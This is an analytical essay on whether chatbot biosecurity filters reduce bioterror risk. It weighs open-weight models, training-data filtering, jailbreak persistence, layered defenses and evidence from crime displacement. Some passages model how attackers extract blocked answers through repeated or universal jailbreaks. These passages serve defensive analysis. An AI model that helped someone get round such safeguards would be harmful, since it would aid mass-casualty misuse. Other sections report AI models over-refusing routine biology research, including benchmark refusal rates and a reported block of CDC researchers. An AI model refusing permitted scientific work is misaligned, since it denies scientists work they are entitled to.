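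These obstacles would probably stop an impulsive novice more often than a patient one, and they would hardly hinder a well-funded group. Some people switch readily, such as the operator of the covert platform in Anthropic's misuse report, who had arranged for a competitor's model to take over whenever Claude refused. But no one seems to have published how many blocked users go on to an open-weight model, and the company that blocked them can't see where they went. My figures for novices and scientists are only guesses about which group switches more.

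### What four months are worth

If open-weight models eventually catch up, a filter on closed models can only delay attackers' access to a given level of help. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* treats a delay of less than a year as a reason not to filter. Whether that is right depends on how the danger develops.

Suppose that unguarded access to a model at some dangerous level adds 0.3 attacks a year. If closed models reach that level first and their filters stop every attempt, attackers must wait four months for open models to catch up. That delay averts 0.1 attacks (0.3 × 4/12). The benefit occurs only once, because attackers then have the same help they would have had without the filters. If the filters stop only 73 percent of attempts, as in the earlier estimate of b, the delay averts 0.073 attacks.

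This calculation assumes that further progress makes no difference once a model has reached the dangerous level. If the danger keeps growing, open models match only older closed models, while the filters on newer closed models withhold more dangerous capabilities. The table compares three hypothetical cases, all starting at 0.3 attacks a year, with perfect filters and open models that stay four months behind closed ones.

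| Attacks averted in | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger stays at 0.3 a year | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Danger grows by 0.3 every year | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Danger doubles every year | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 2.86 |

When the danger doubles every year, the filters avert almost 30 times as many attacks over five years as when it stays the same. They would reduce the number of attacks when the danger doubles from 13.4 to 10.6. Both critics and defenders of the filters could cite this result, because the filters avert 2.8 attacks but most still happen.

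There are reasons to expect either pattern. Written advice may have a limit, because once a model can explain everything that words can convey, a better one won't improve a novice's manual skill. But Anthropic's policy has a second threshold, for models that could help experts pursue new biological weapons, and Marshall and colleagues note that the company judged Opus 4.8 to be below it. That suggests at least two steps, with a separate delay to be gained at each.

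*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post written soon after the release of Opus 4, expects the harm to keep growing, first because amateurs would succeed more often and later because models would help design new weapons. Its author guesses that releasing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models could give that help, so delaying a release by four months would save about 33,000 lives in expectation. The author calls the yearly guess quite uncertain. It is about eight times Righetti's figure of 12,000 deaths a year for lone attackers, and most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

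A delay is worth more if governments use the time to add other protections. The same author thinks that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this first level of ability, so a four-month delay would matter a great deal if a screening law took effect in that time. If governments acted only after the first attack, the filters might just postpone both the attack and the response.

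### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer that releases a model's weights can't attach a lasting filter to it, but it can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. The best-known public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers removed safe stand-ins for weapons-related material from the training data, then compared the resulting models with ordinary ones (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*).

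*The Open-Weight Problem* reports that the filtered models did little better than chance on tests of dangerous biological knowledge and about as well as unfiltered models on most other tasks. The filtering added less than one percent to the computing needed for training. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of material that had been removed, they still did much worse than the unfiltered models, which makes the filtering harder to undo than refusal training has usually been.

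However, the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, and a much larger model might be able to work out some of what its developer left out of the training data. A filtered model could also still use dangerous information that someone gave it, and none of the defenses in the study withstood the strongest attacks. Filtering therefore protects best against people who rely on the model to identify the important facts, and least against a scientist who already has the right papers.

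OpenAI used this kind of filtering for its gpt-oss models in August 2025, reusing a filter it had built for GPT-4o. It also delayed the release for more safety testing and trained a version to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous the model could become. Özcan and colleagues write that OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. That comparison doesn't show how much the filtering helped. Measuring that would require a second copy of the model trained on unfiltered data.

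BioTIER can't show it either, because it doesn't check whether answers are correct, and a model with gaps in its knowledge may give confident but wrong answers. A wrong answer could be a better safeguard than a refusal when the user is a novice who can't tell that it's wrong.

Not every developer filters this way. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal details and sexual content from Beam's training data, but says it will add filtering for specific harms in future models.

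Filtering out virology data might cut the risk to a half or a third, according to a guess in the post on open-weight releases. In the example, halving the risk would avert 0.15 attacks a year for as long as the reduction lasted, more in one year than the four-month delay averts in total. But every developer of a capable open-weight model would have to filter out the data, because attackers could choose any model whose developer had not.

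### The case for releasing models anyway

Open release has large benefits, most of them unrelated to biology. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers using phones to diagnose cassava disease without a signal. It also calculates that the best open model scores three points below the best closed model on a general index and costs 60 percent as much. Reflection adds that outsiders can inspect an open model, find its weaknesses and help fix them, and that open weights keep the benefits of AI from going to only a few companies.

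The language and farming examples involve small or specialized models, so they are weak arguments for releasing the most capable ones. Outside research is a more direct argument. The author who expects 100,000 deaths a year still thinks releasing such models probably does more good than harm, because safety researchers could study them freely and the public would better understand what AI can do. Both might lower the chance of humans losing control of far more powerful systems, which the author considers the greater danger. The author calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and declines to campaign for such releases. One commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, in which case developers could withhold the largest and keep most of the benefit.

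Özcan and colleagues want a middle course in which more capable models face stricter conditions and developers release a model only after showing that they can manage the risks. Some weights might go only to verified users. Getting everyone to agree is difficult. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable safety evaluations.

Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have done little to lower s, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. By Raschka's figures, removing every American open model would leave the lag at about three months, while removing the Chinese ones would lengthen it to about six. In the example where the danger stays the same, those three extra months would prevent another 0.075 attacks, a one-time reduction.

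## What an imperfect barrier still does

A blocked attacker who wants to switch to an open-weight model has to find one, get it running and learn what it can do. Friction is the time, money, effort and risk of detection that an imperfect barrier adds. Defenders of the filters say that friction stops some attempts and exposes others. Critics doubt that inconvenience would put off anyone prepared to commit mass murder.

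Both may be right about different attackers. An attacker who gives up after a refusal loses their whole chance of success, so d in the formula is at its maximum. One who continues more slowly loses part of that chance, and one who quickly finds an equally good substitute loses none of it.

### How friction can end an attempt

Delay gives other people more time to notice an attacker's preparations and step in. The hypothetical novice in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues needed ten weeks with an unguarded model and sixteen with a guarded one. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each week that a relative, a supplier or the police will stop the attacker. The chance of being stopped is then 40 percent over ten weeks and 56 percent over sixteen. Police in Gujarat say they stopped the doctor accused of making ricin before he had finished. A safeguard raises the chance of being stopped only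 if it keeps slowing the attacker down, which a lasting jailbreak prevents.

A chatbot's advantage is that it saves work, and a filter can remove that advantage without being unbeatable. Clymer and colleagues point out that jailbreaking a model may take more time than its answer would save. If an answer saves three hours in the library but takes five hours to extract, the attacker is better off in the library. If the same five hours unlock 20 such answers, they save 60 hours in the library, and the jailbreak is worth the effort.

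An attacker may also doubt the answers. The Frontier Model Forum lists an experimental technique called tar pitting, in which the system gives a suspicious user slow, useless or wrong answers without revealing that it is doing so. The Forum warns that sophisticated users may eventually notice, and that a legitimate researcher flagged by mistake could be badly misled. Even without tar pitting, a novice who has manipulated a chatbot into answering has no good way to check the answers, and so may doubt even accurate ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as answers given without safeguards, so this doubt would often be misplaced.

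Fear of being noticed is harder to assess in someone who expects to die or go to prison. Economists and criminologists often assume that a person commits a crime when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

where p is the person's own estimate of the chance of success. A long sentence raises the cost, which a fanatic may ignore. Monitoring also lowers p, and a fanatic does care about that, because an attacker arrested during the planning has failed. Detection could therefore deter someone whom punishment would not.

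### Evidence from other fields

Nobody has measured how many would-be attackers give up when a chatbot refuses. Researchers have measured the effects of other kinds of barriers, but usually on people less patient than would-be attackers.

Criminologists use the word displacement for what this debate calls substitution. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, usually in particular places. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarizes their results. The evaluations checked for displacement 572 times and found it 26 percent of the time. In 27 percent of the checks, they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the project's target. A closer analysis of 13 studies found that when crime moved nearby, the increase there was usually smaller than the project's reduction.

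The 26 percent is a share of checks, not of offenders, so it can't be used as a value for s. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that some displacement can't be detected, for example when offenders move to a place that supplies no data. It lists three things that make displacement more likely: strong motivation, familiarity with the alternatives and a good opportunity nearby. A bioterrorist would be strongly motivated, and another company's chatbot is familiar and a few seconds away, so switching between chatbots is probably much more common than switching between street corners. Running a large model privately is less familiar. The Center notes that even highly motivated offenders need time to learn a new method, which suggests that such people would be delayed, but not that many would quit.

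Some of the best evidence that a barrier can save lives comes from places where many people had killed themselves. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) covers 17 studies, most of them of physical barriers. Restricting access reduced suicides at the sites by 91 percent. Suicides at other sites of the same type hardly changed, and suicides by the same method across the wider area fell by 23 percent. At sites of a different or unspecified type, suicides rose by 19 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from a 10 percent fall to a 58 percent rise.

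An earlier analysis of only six studies, by some of the same researchers, found an increase at other sites, though still a fall overall. All the studies come from high-income countries, and Too and colleagues rated most of them at moderate risk of bias. Still, the results are strong evidence against the idea that a determined person always finds another way.

The evidence that obstacles prevent suicides applies poorly to a patient attacker. The usual explanation for it is that suicidal crises are often short, so a person who meets an obstacle may survive until the crisis passes. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, count something as a misuse attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it. The evidence applies better to someone who asks a chatbot about a weapon in a moment of rage. That person might give up after a refusal, though no one would know whether it had prevented anything.

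**Explosives.** Controls on the ingredients of homemade bombs involve attackers much more like the ones AI developers worry about. In 2013 the European Union restricted public sales of certain chemicals and required sellers to report suspicious purchases. According to the European Commission's first assessment, summarized in the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2017), fewer of the chemicals were on the market, sellers had reported no serious economic losses, and governments were receiving more reports of suspicious purchases, disappearances and thefts. But officials struggled to reach every shop and to police internet sales.

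A year later the Commission was less satisfied. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018), which reproduces the Commission's reasoning, terrorists had used homemade explosives in the vast majority of attacks in the EU and had developed new methods, partly to avoid the controls. There were also reports of criminals shopping online or in countries with looser rules. The EU tightened the rules in 2019. In November 2025 it was still evaluating the result, according to the European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025).

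This mixed record carries over well to chatbots. Terrorists adapted to the controls and looked for the weakest seller, much as a blocked chatbot user might look for the least guarded model. But the controls also produced reports that police could investigate, although some of the increase in reports must come from the new duty to report. We can't tell from these documents how many attacks the rules prevented, because they contain no comparison with what would have happened without the rules.

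**Hijacking.** Research on airline hijackings is the most relevant of the four because it separates ideological attackers from other hijackers. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) examined 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003. New attempts became less frequent after airports introduced metal detectors and put law enforcement officers at passenger checkpoints. The economist William Landes had earlier estimated that without such measures there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that occurred.

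Many hijackers in those years wanted money or a flight to Cuba. Dugan and colleagues analyzed terrorist hijackings separately and found that the policies had significantly reduced nonterrorist hijackings but not terrorist ones. This finding is probably the best evidence for the critics' view of friction.

Terrorists may also have switched to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler found strong evidence of this in data from 1968 to 1988 (*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, 1993). CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention programs, describes a later analysis of five studies. In that analysis, airport screening was followed by about six fewer hijackings per period and about seven more terrorist incidents of other kinds, and the combined change was not statistically significant.

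These findings are hard to reconcile, because if screening didn't reduce terrorist hijackings, it isn't clear what the additional bombings and kidnappings were replacing. The data are also old, and Public Safety Canada, a government department, reports that the wider literature contains almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. These few studies of the 1970s and 1980s give no reason to assume that friction often stops an ideological attacker, though they are too limited to show that it never does.

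### When the attacker switches to another weapon

If friction from a safeguard leads an attacker to switch from biology to a gun or a bomb, rather than to another chatbot, the attack can no longer start an epidemic. By Righetti's central estimates, someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of making and releasing a virus would cause 50 deaths in expectation (0.0001 × a 0.2 chance of an epidemic × 2,500,000 deaths). If that person instead carried out a bombing that killed ten, expected deaths would fall by 40.

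The switch makes matters worse if the attacker is incompetent enough. With a chance of success below about 1 in 50,000, the virus project would cause fewer than ten expected deaths, and society would be better off if the attacker kept wasting time on it. Aum Shinrikyo apparently harmed no one with its biological attacks, but it did harm people with sarin. Friction is therefore most valuable against attackers with some real chance of success, and turning away those with none could even lead to more deaths.

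### Trying again and again

A persistent attacker doesn't need a high chance of success on any one try. Suppose each attempt to get a blocked answer has a 5 percent chance of working. The chance of at least one success is 51 percent after 14 tries and 99 percent after 90. If failed attempts have no consequences, a filter that blocks 95 percent of attempts only delays a persistent attacker.

Now suppose that each try also has a 10 percent chance of detection, and that detection ends the attempt. The chance that a try succeeds, is detected, or both is 0.05 + 0.10 − (0.05 × 0.10), or 14.5 percent. The attacker's chance of succeeding before or at the first detection therefore falls from near certainty to 0.05 ÷ 0.145, or about 34 percent, even though the filter is no better at blocking.

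This argument's weakness is that it assumes detection ends the attempt. A ban does little if the user can come back, as the operator of the covert platform and the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, and if nobody tells the police, as with the ChatGPT users who asked about poisons. The table shows how quickly the protection disappears when banned users return. The last column is for a project in which the attacker has to extract three answers separately.

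| Share of detected attackers who return | Chance of getting one answer | Chance of getting three answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 3% |
| Half | 51% | 12% |
| Nine in ten | 84% | 58% |
| All | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

(The calculation assumes unlimited patience and the same odds on every try. In practice attackers learn from their failures, and a company may watch a suspicious user more closely.)

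The last column also shows why universal jailbreaks matter so much. Someone who has to break the safeguard again for each of the three answers has a 3 percent chance of collecting them all without being stopped, but the chance stays at 34 percent if the first success unlocks everything.

Clymer and colleagues designed their hypothetical safeguards with this problem in mind. In their scenario, the developer checks users' identities, so a banned novice has trouble opening a new account and is likely to attract suspicion by trying. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviews the worst cases and reports them to the authorities. Because so much depends on the identity check, a separate team of testers measures how hard it is to beat. The developer also retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks,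 and it buys jailbreaks on the black market if their price falls to what a novice might pay.

Real companies do only some of this. The Frontier Model Forum describes identity checks for ordinary users as experimental, and notes that people can fool them and that they raise privacy concerns. The checks also protect only the company that uses them, since a banned user can switch to a competitor or to a downloaded model that requires no account. But if the company reports the user to the police, they can investigate that person even after the switch.

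### Adding up leaky layers

Defenders of the filters seldom claim that the filters alone will stop an attack, but argue that several imperfect barriers in sequence can stop nearly all attackers. If three barriers each let 30 percent of attackers through and fail independently, only 2.7 percent get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose half of attackers are unskilled and pass each barrier 5 percent of the time, while the other half are skilled and pass each one 55 percent of the time. Each barrier alone would still let 30 percent of attackers through. But 0.01 percent of the unskilled and 16.6 percent of the skilled would pass all three, so 8.3 percent of all attackers would get through, nearly all of them skilled. That is about three times the 2.7 percent expected if the barriers were independent.

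Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe the same mistake in the history of software. Engineers hoped that if two teams wrote a program separately, and each version failed once in a thousand uses, both would fail only once in a million. In experiments, the versions failed together far more often than that, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two versions were still much more reliable on average than one. Similarly, Frei (2013) found that many more attacks got past several layers of commercial computer security products than would have if the layers failed independently.

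The layers inside a chatbot service share weaknesses too. A dangerous question that looks like routine research may get past the model's refusal training, the classifier and the account monitor for the same reason, so it is risky to multiply OpenAI's separate failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Layers can also stop more attackers together than they would if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. In the example, that could mean replacing the third barrier with one that lets through 55 percent of unskilled attackers but only 5 percent of skilled ones.

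| Three barriers, each letting 30% through on average | Unskilled half who pass all three | Skilled half who pass all three | All attackers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong against everyone | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| All weak against skilled attackers | 0.01% | 16.6% | 8.3% |
| Third barrier strong against skilled attackers | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

Critics can use the same arithmetic. Suppose a fourth barrier joins the three that are all weak against skilled attackers, and it stops every unskilled attacker but no skilled ones. It blocks half of all attackers, which would look impressive in a company's report, but the share who get past every barrier stays at 8.3 percent because the other three would have stopped everyone it blocks. A high block rate is therefore weak evidence of a filter's value unless one also knows who gets past it and what barriers they face next.

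### What stands behind the filter

Carrying out a biological attack takes more than questioning a chatbot. The table lists the chatbot's safeguards alongside three other barriers. It draws on the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy and *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center.

| Barrier | Where it acts | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level safeguards | Planning and solving problems | Skilled users can disguise their purpose, and open-weight models have no lasting filter |
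| DNA-synthesis screening | Ordering genetic material | No American rule binds every private supplier |
| Controls on materials and equipment | Getting supplies and laboratory access | Approved staff already have access, and enforcement varies between countries |
| Outbreak detection | After people fall ill | Health systems often notice only once a disease is spreading |

In DNA-synthesis screening, suppliers check their customers and the sequences they order. This covers a weakness that no chatbot company can fix, because screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. It is just as useful if s is close to one, meaning that filters on closed models do almost nothing.

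But screening is also imperfect. According to a Belfer Center report, American policy has improved it for federally funded research but has not created binding rules for all private suppliers. The report calls for Congress to close that gap and also recommends a federal license for buying sensitive laboratory equipment. It describes the physical obstacles to an attack as real but weakening.

Most of these barriers share at least one weakness, their reliance on trusted institutions. A virologist at a respected laboratory may qualify for trusted access to a chatbot, pass a DNA supplier's customer check, and already have the equipment. The Frontier Model Forum includes vetting laboratory staff among its safeguards but notes that vetting may not predict what someone will later want to do. The three barriers before an attack could all fail together for such a person, as they do for the skilled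 half in the example.

Outbreak detection is the most independent of the four because testing wastewater or sequencing samples from patients could reveal a new virus whether it came from a novice, a professor or an animal market. It can't prevent an attack or the first infections, but it reduces the number of deaths. The Belfer Center thinks current systems react too slowly.

A chatbot's filter acts before the other barriers, when stopping someone takes the least effort and a suspicious conversation can still alert an investigator. It is weakest against trained people, many of whom could also get past later barriers that rely on credentials. The filter probably adds the most protection against people with partial training and no institution behind them, who may be able to use a chatbot's help but would struggle to pass a supplier's check.

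### Could a weak layer do harm?

A barrier that stops a few attackers could still leave people less safe if officials trust it so much that they don't regulate DNA suppliers. Filters might also take money and attention that would do more good elsewhere.

How much complacency it would take to outweigh the filters' benefit depends on what the complacency displaces. Suppose a screening law would halve the number of attacks and has a 60 percent chance of passing if there are no filters. Expected attacks are then 70 percent of what they would be with neither filters nor law. If the existence of filters lowers the law's chance to 40 percent, expected attacks rise to 80 percent, not counting any the filters prevent. The filters would have to stop one attack in eight just to make up for the law's lower chance of passing. Filters that stopped only one in 20 would do net harm, even though they would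 not be theater in the sense of doing nothing.

There is little evidence that filters have led people to neglect other barriers. American DNA suppliers already had no general duty to screen orders before chatbots existed, so filters didn't create that gap, though they might prolong it. Specialists who support filters usually ask for other barriers too. The Belfer Center recommends outside audits of AI safeguards along with universal screening and better outbreak detection, and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the AI companies, says measures outside the model complement the companies' own. But specialists are the least likely to be lulled, and nobody seems to have asked legislators whether filters make other barriers seem less urgent to them.

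Chatbot safeguards are more likely to divert skilled people from other biosecurity work than to divert money. AI companies pay for their own filters, and if they stopped, the savings would not go to wastewater monitoring. But a virologist who spends a year testing a chatbot can't spend that year improving a screening database, and few virologists do either kind of work.

Complacency inside the companies may be the more serious danger, because a developer that trusts its safeguards may release a model it would otherwise have held back. If it assumes that three layers fail independently when they actually share a weakness, it could expect 2.7 percent of attackers to get through when three times as many do. Clymer and colleagues propose testing the safeguards after release and restricting access before the estimated risk passes the limit. This would catch a rise in jailbreaks, but it would be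 slower to reveal a skilled user whose questions never looked suspicious, because the filter and the testers might both miss the misuse.

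## What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Almost everyone who asks a chatbot about biology has a harmless reason, so even an accurate filter blocks more innocent people than attackers. Suppose 10 million biology questions include 100 from people planning an attack. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would block 95 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones. Developers call blocking legitimate requests "over-refusal".

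The charge of security theater is appealing partly because the safeguards also block legitimate questions. A biologist notices every blocked question, but nobody can point to an attack that a filter prevented.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, as are their 5.1 successors, and Mythos is the less guarded version.

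Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as far ahead of its rivals for drug discovery and scientific research, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. AI researchers objected when they learned that it passed questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier Opus model. The health-industry outlet HLTH (2026) reports that the drug-discovery work Anthropic highlighted used Mythos 5, which was open only to selected biology researchers and members of another restricted program. Most customers therefore couldn't use the abilities Anthropic had advertised.

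The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the over-blocking became a running joke. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. These anecdotes don't establish an error rate, but they fit Anthropic's account. The company says it expected "a high number of false positives" and accepted them so that people in other fields could use Fable 5 without waiting weeks or months for it to refine the filter.

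If biologists would otherwise have been using Opus 4.8, they lost less than the blocked questions suggest, because Fable's fallback gave them that same model. They missed out on the improvement from Opus to Fable and had to put up with the interruptions.

The filter caught so much because Anthropic had given it a very wide safety margin. Biology requests range from clearly harmless, through very probably harmless and dual-use, to clearly harmful. A classifier can't sort them perfectly, and attackers try to make their requests look innocent. If Anthropic blocked only dual-use and clearly harmful requests, a dangerous request that the classifier scored slightly too low would get through. Blocking the very probably harmless requests as well leaves room for such mistakes.

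In August, Anthropic narrowed the margin by rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from inside and outside the company, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retraining the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent across its products, and Fable 5 could answer far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. If the mix of questions was similar before and after, roughly 85 percent of the original fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic now thinks it can safely allow.

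An average like that is possible even when the change differs greatly between groups. Suppose that, of 1,000 fallbacks at launch, 900 came from the general public and 100 from professional biologists. If the revision removed 94 percent of the public's fallbacks and 5 percent of the biologists', the total would still fall by 85 percent. Something like this probably happened, because Fable 5 still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

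It is hard to allow only medical work in these fields. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germs the vaccines protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom.

Later that month, Anthropic offered researchers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). The company said its science program had until then mostly supported work in biology, a field in which its strongest public model was heavily restricted.

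Fable 5.1 followed in September and could still redirect biology requests to Opus 5, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. The firm advises researchers to record which model they used, log every fallback and repeat important analyses. A fallback can change the model partway through a project, so scientists may have to spend time checking results even when they get an answer. Fable 5.2, released in November, also has strong biology safeguards. Anthropic limits its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organizations. The 85 percent figure describes Fable 5 in August and may not hold for Fable 5.1 or 5.2.

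### Routine work and concealed hazards

The case that safeguards are security theater is much stronger if a filter stops honest users more often than it stops dangerous work. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found something close to that in *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

Fourteen specialists wrote two sets of tasks for AI agents. The 61 Routine tasks come from published research. In one, the agent designs small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The 46 Red-Team tasks are the ones with concealed hazards described earlier. The team ran every task three times on each of the 16 combinations of model and software, for 5,136 runs in all.

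The combinations refused between 7 and 74 percent of the Routine tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the Red-Team tasks. Nearly all of them refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. The Opus models refused the most on both sets, so a biologist whom Fable's filter sends to Opus may well be refused again. The tests did not include Fable.

Combinations that refused more of one set also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect). Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react mainly to a request's wording, not the underlying biology. The GPT-5.5 results fit that explanation, since OpenAI's outer filter stopped 40 percent of the Routine tasks and the model itself declined only another 4 percent after working on them.

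This is the best evidence for the charge of theater, because it suggests that the filter hinders honest scientists and misses the people it is meant to stop. But the two sets of tasks differ in wording as well as in danger. The Routine tasks are full of words like "pathogen," while the specialists wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. The benchmark therefore covers only two of the four possible combinations of danger and wording.

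| | Harmless purpose | Dangerous purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | Routine tasks | Not tested |
| Ordinary wording | Not tested | Red-Team tasks |

Suppose one filter blocks 60 percent of alarmingly worded requests and 30 percent of all others, whether or not they are dangerous. A second filter also blocks 60 percent of harmless requests with alarming wording and 30 percent of dangerous requests with ordinary wording, but it blocks 95 percent of requests that are both alarming and dangerous and only 5 percent of those that are neither. Both filters would score 60 percent on the Routine tasks and 30 percent on the Red-Team tasks, although the second is far better. Neither set of tasks tests requests that are both alarming and dangerous (top right), such as those from a novice who openly asks for help with a weapon, yet many filters are designed mainly to stop that person.

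The Routine tasks are also not meant to be perfectly safe. Wintermute and colleagues say a developer could reasonably refuse some of them, though that would mean applying a stricter standard than the journals that published the original work. Patrick Boyle, who has complained about the filters, is a co-author, but so is Jens Kuhn, the bioweapons expert who worries about chatbots helping skilled biologists.

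Other tests show that the safeguards can sometimes distinguish safe requests from dangerous ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of SecureBio's high-risk questions but almost none of its safe ones. *ABC-Bench* (2026) included a task whose wording hid a harmful purpose, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. Refusals were rare on another task, which involved a laboratory robot, so the models weren't rejecting everything biological.

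Wintermute and colleagues hoped that models would do better if they could reason about a task. When the team asked them to judge each task instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected 14.5 to 19.6 percent of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13 percent. However, GPT-5.5's own refusals of Routine tasks reached 20 percent in one combination, compared with 4 percent when it was asked to do the work. The extra reasoning may have made it more likely to refuse tasks in general. The results are preliminary because the outer filter blocked so many requests.

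### Who decides what counts as legitimate?

Weidener and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by using matched prompts. Each set contains three requests for the same protein-design work on different targets: a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. The 19 models received identical prompts, and their rates of outright refusal ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

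How often a scientist is refused depends heavily on which company's model they use. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with the others (uncertainty range about 6 to 78). Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety code, which suggests they came from a standard filter rather than a separate judgment about each request.

Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J to measure how well a model separates risky prompts from harmless ones. The score is the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses, so a model that refused everything or nothing would score zero. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in how often it refused, which suggests that a high refusal rate is a poor sign of a well-designed safeguard.

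But the score counts a refusal as correct if the prompt concerns a tightly controlled toxin, even when the request is for a protein that binds the toxin and might help treat poisoning. BioSecBench-Refusal classes very similar work as routine, so the same refusal could improve a model's score on one benchmark and count as over-refusal on the other. Part of the dispute over how much safeguards hinder legitimate users is therefore about how much risky medical research a public chatbot should support, which a better classifier can't settle.

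Refusals also do more damage as scientists hand whole projects to AI agents. If a filter wrongly stops 2 percent of steps, a 30-step project has about a 55 percent chance of finishing uninterrupted (0.98^30). Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

### The hantavirus report

The most serious claim about over-refusal is that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from working with information about pathogens during an outbreak of hantavirus, a potentially deadly infection. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported the claim. Axios' *Hantavirus response stokes questions about CDC* (2026) had earlier reported that the CDC was evacuating 17 Americans in May 2026 after a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship.

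There is little evidence for this claim. It appears in one sentence, with no source of its own, in a Next Web article that draws on The Wall Street Journal. The article doesn't say which version of Claude was involved, how many researchers it blocked or whether the block delayed anything. Neither the CDC nor Anthropic seems to have confirmed the incident publicly.

In *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a forum discussion from around the time of the outbreak, one user wrote that Claude answered questions about the virus but flagged the chat when asked about developing a vaccine. A filter could plausibly have caught similar questions from the CDC, but the post doesn't show that one did.

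Fable 5's near-total block is unlikely to explain the whole episode, because Anthropic released the model in June, weeks after the evacuation. The CDC (2026) closed its response on 24 June. If the report is accurate, an older Claude model with narrower restrictions may have been responsible, which would mean the problem was not limited to Fable's launch.

A blocked researcher could switch to another company's chatbot, just as an attacker could, which reduces both the filter's burden on research and its protection against misuse. But honest users often have fewer options than attackers, because an employer may approve only one chatbot and most scientists won't risk their jobs by using a jailbreak.

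### Letting verified scientists through

Trusted access is meant to reduce this burden without giving everyone the same abilities. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. According to IntuitionLabs, the program was invitation-only in early September. Researchers can now apply.

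OpenAI's programs, described earlier, also vet applicants, but they are for organizations, not individuals. Vetting makes sense if the danger depends on who is asking. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a public assistant and a platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard. One participant in the hantavirus discussion joked that Anthropic would reserve its biology model for "Big Pharma," and vetting does favor established laboratories, which can prove their legitimacy much more easily than independent researchers, students or small companies can.

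Verification also takes time, which people don't have at the start of an outbreak. The data-access scheme that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed would lift its restrictions for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak. A similar rule for chatbots, or approving public health agencies in advance, would deal with the problem The Next Web described.

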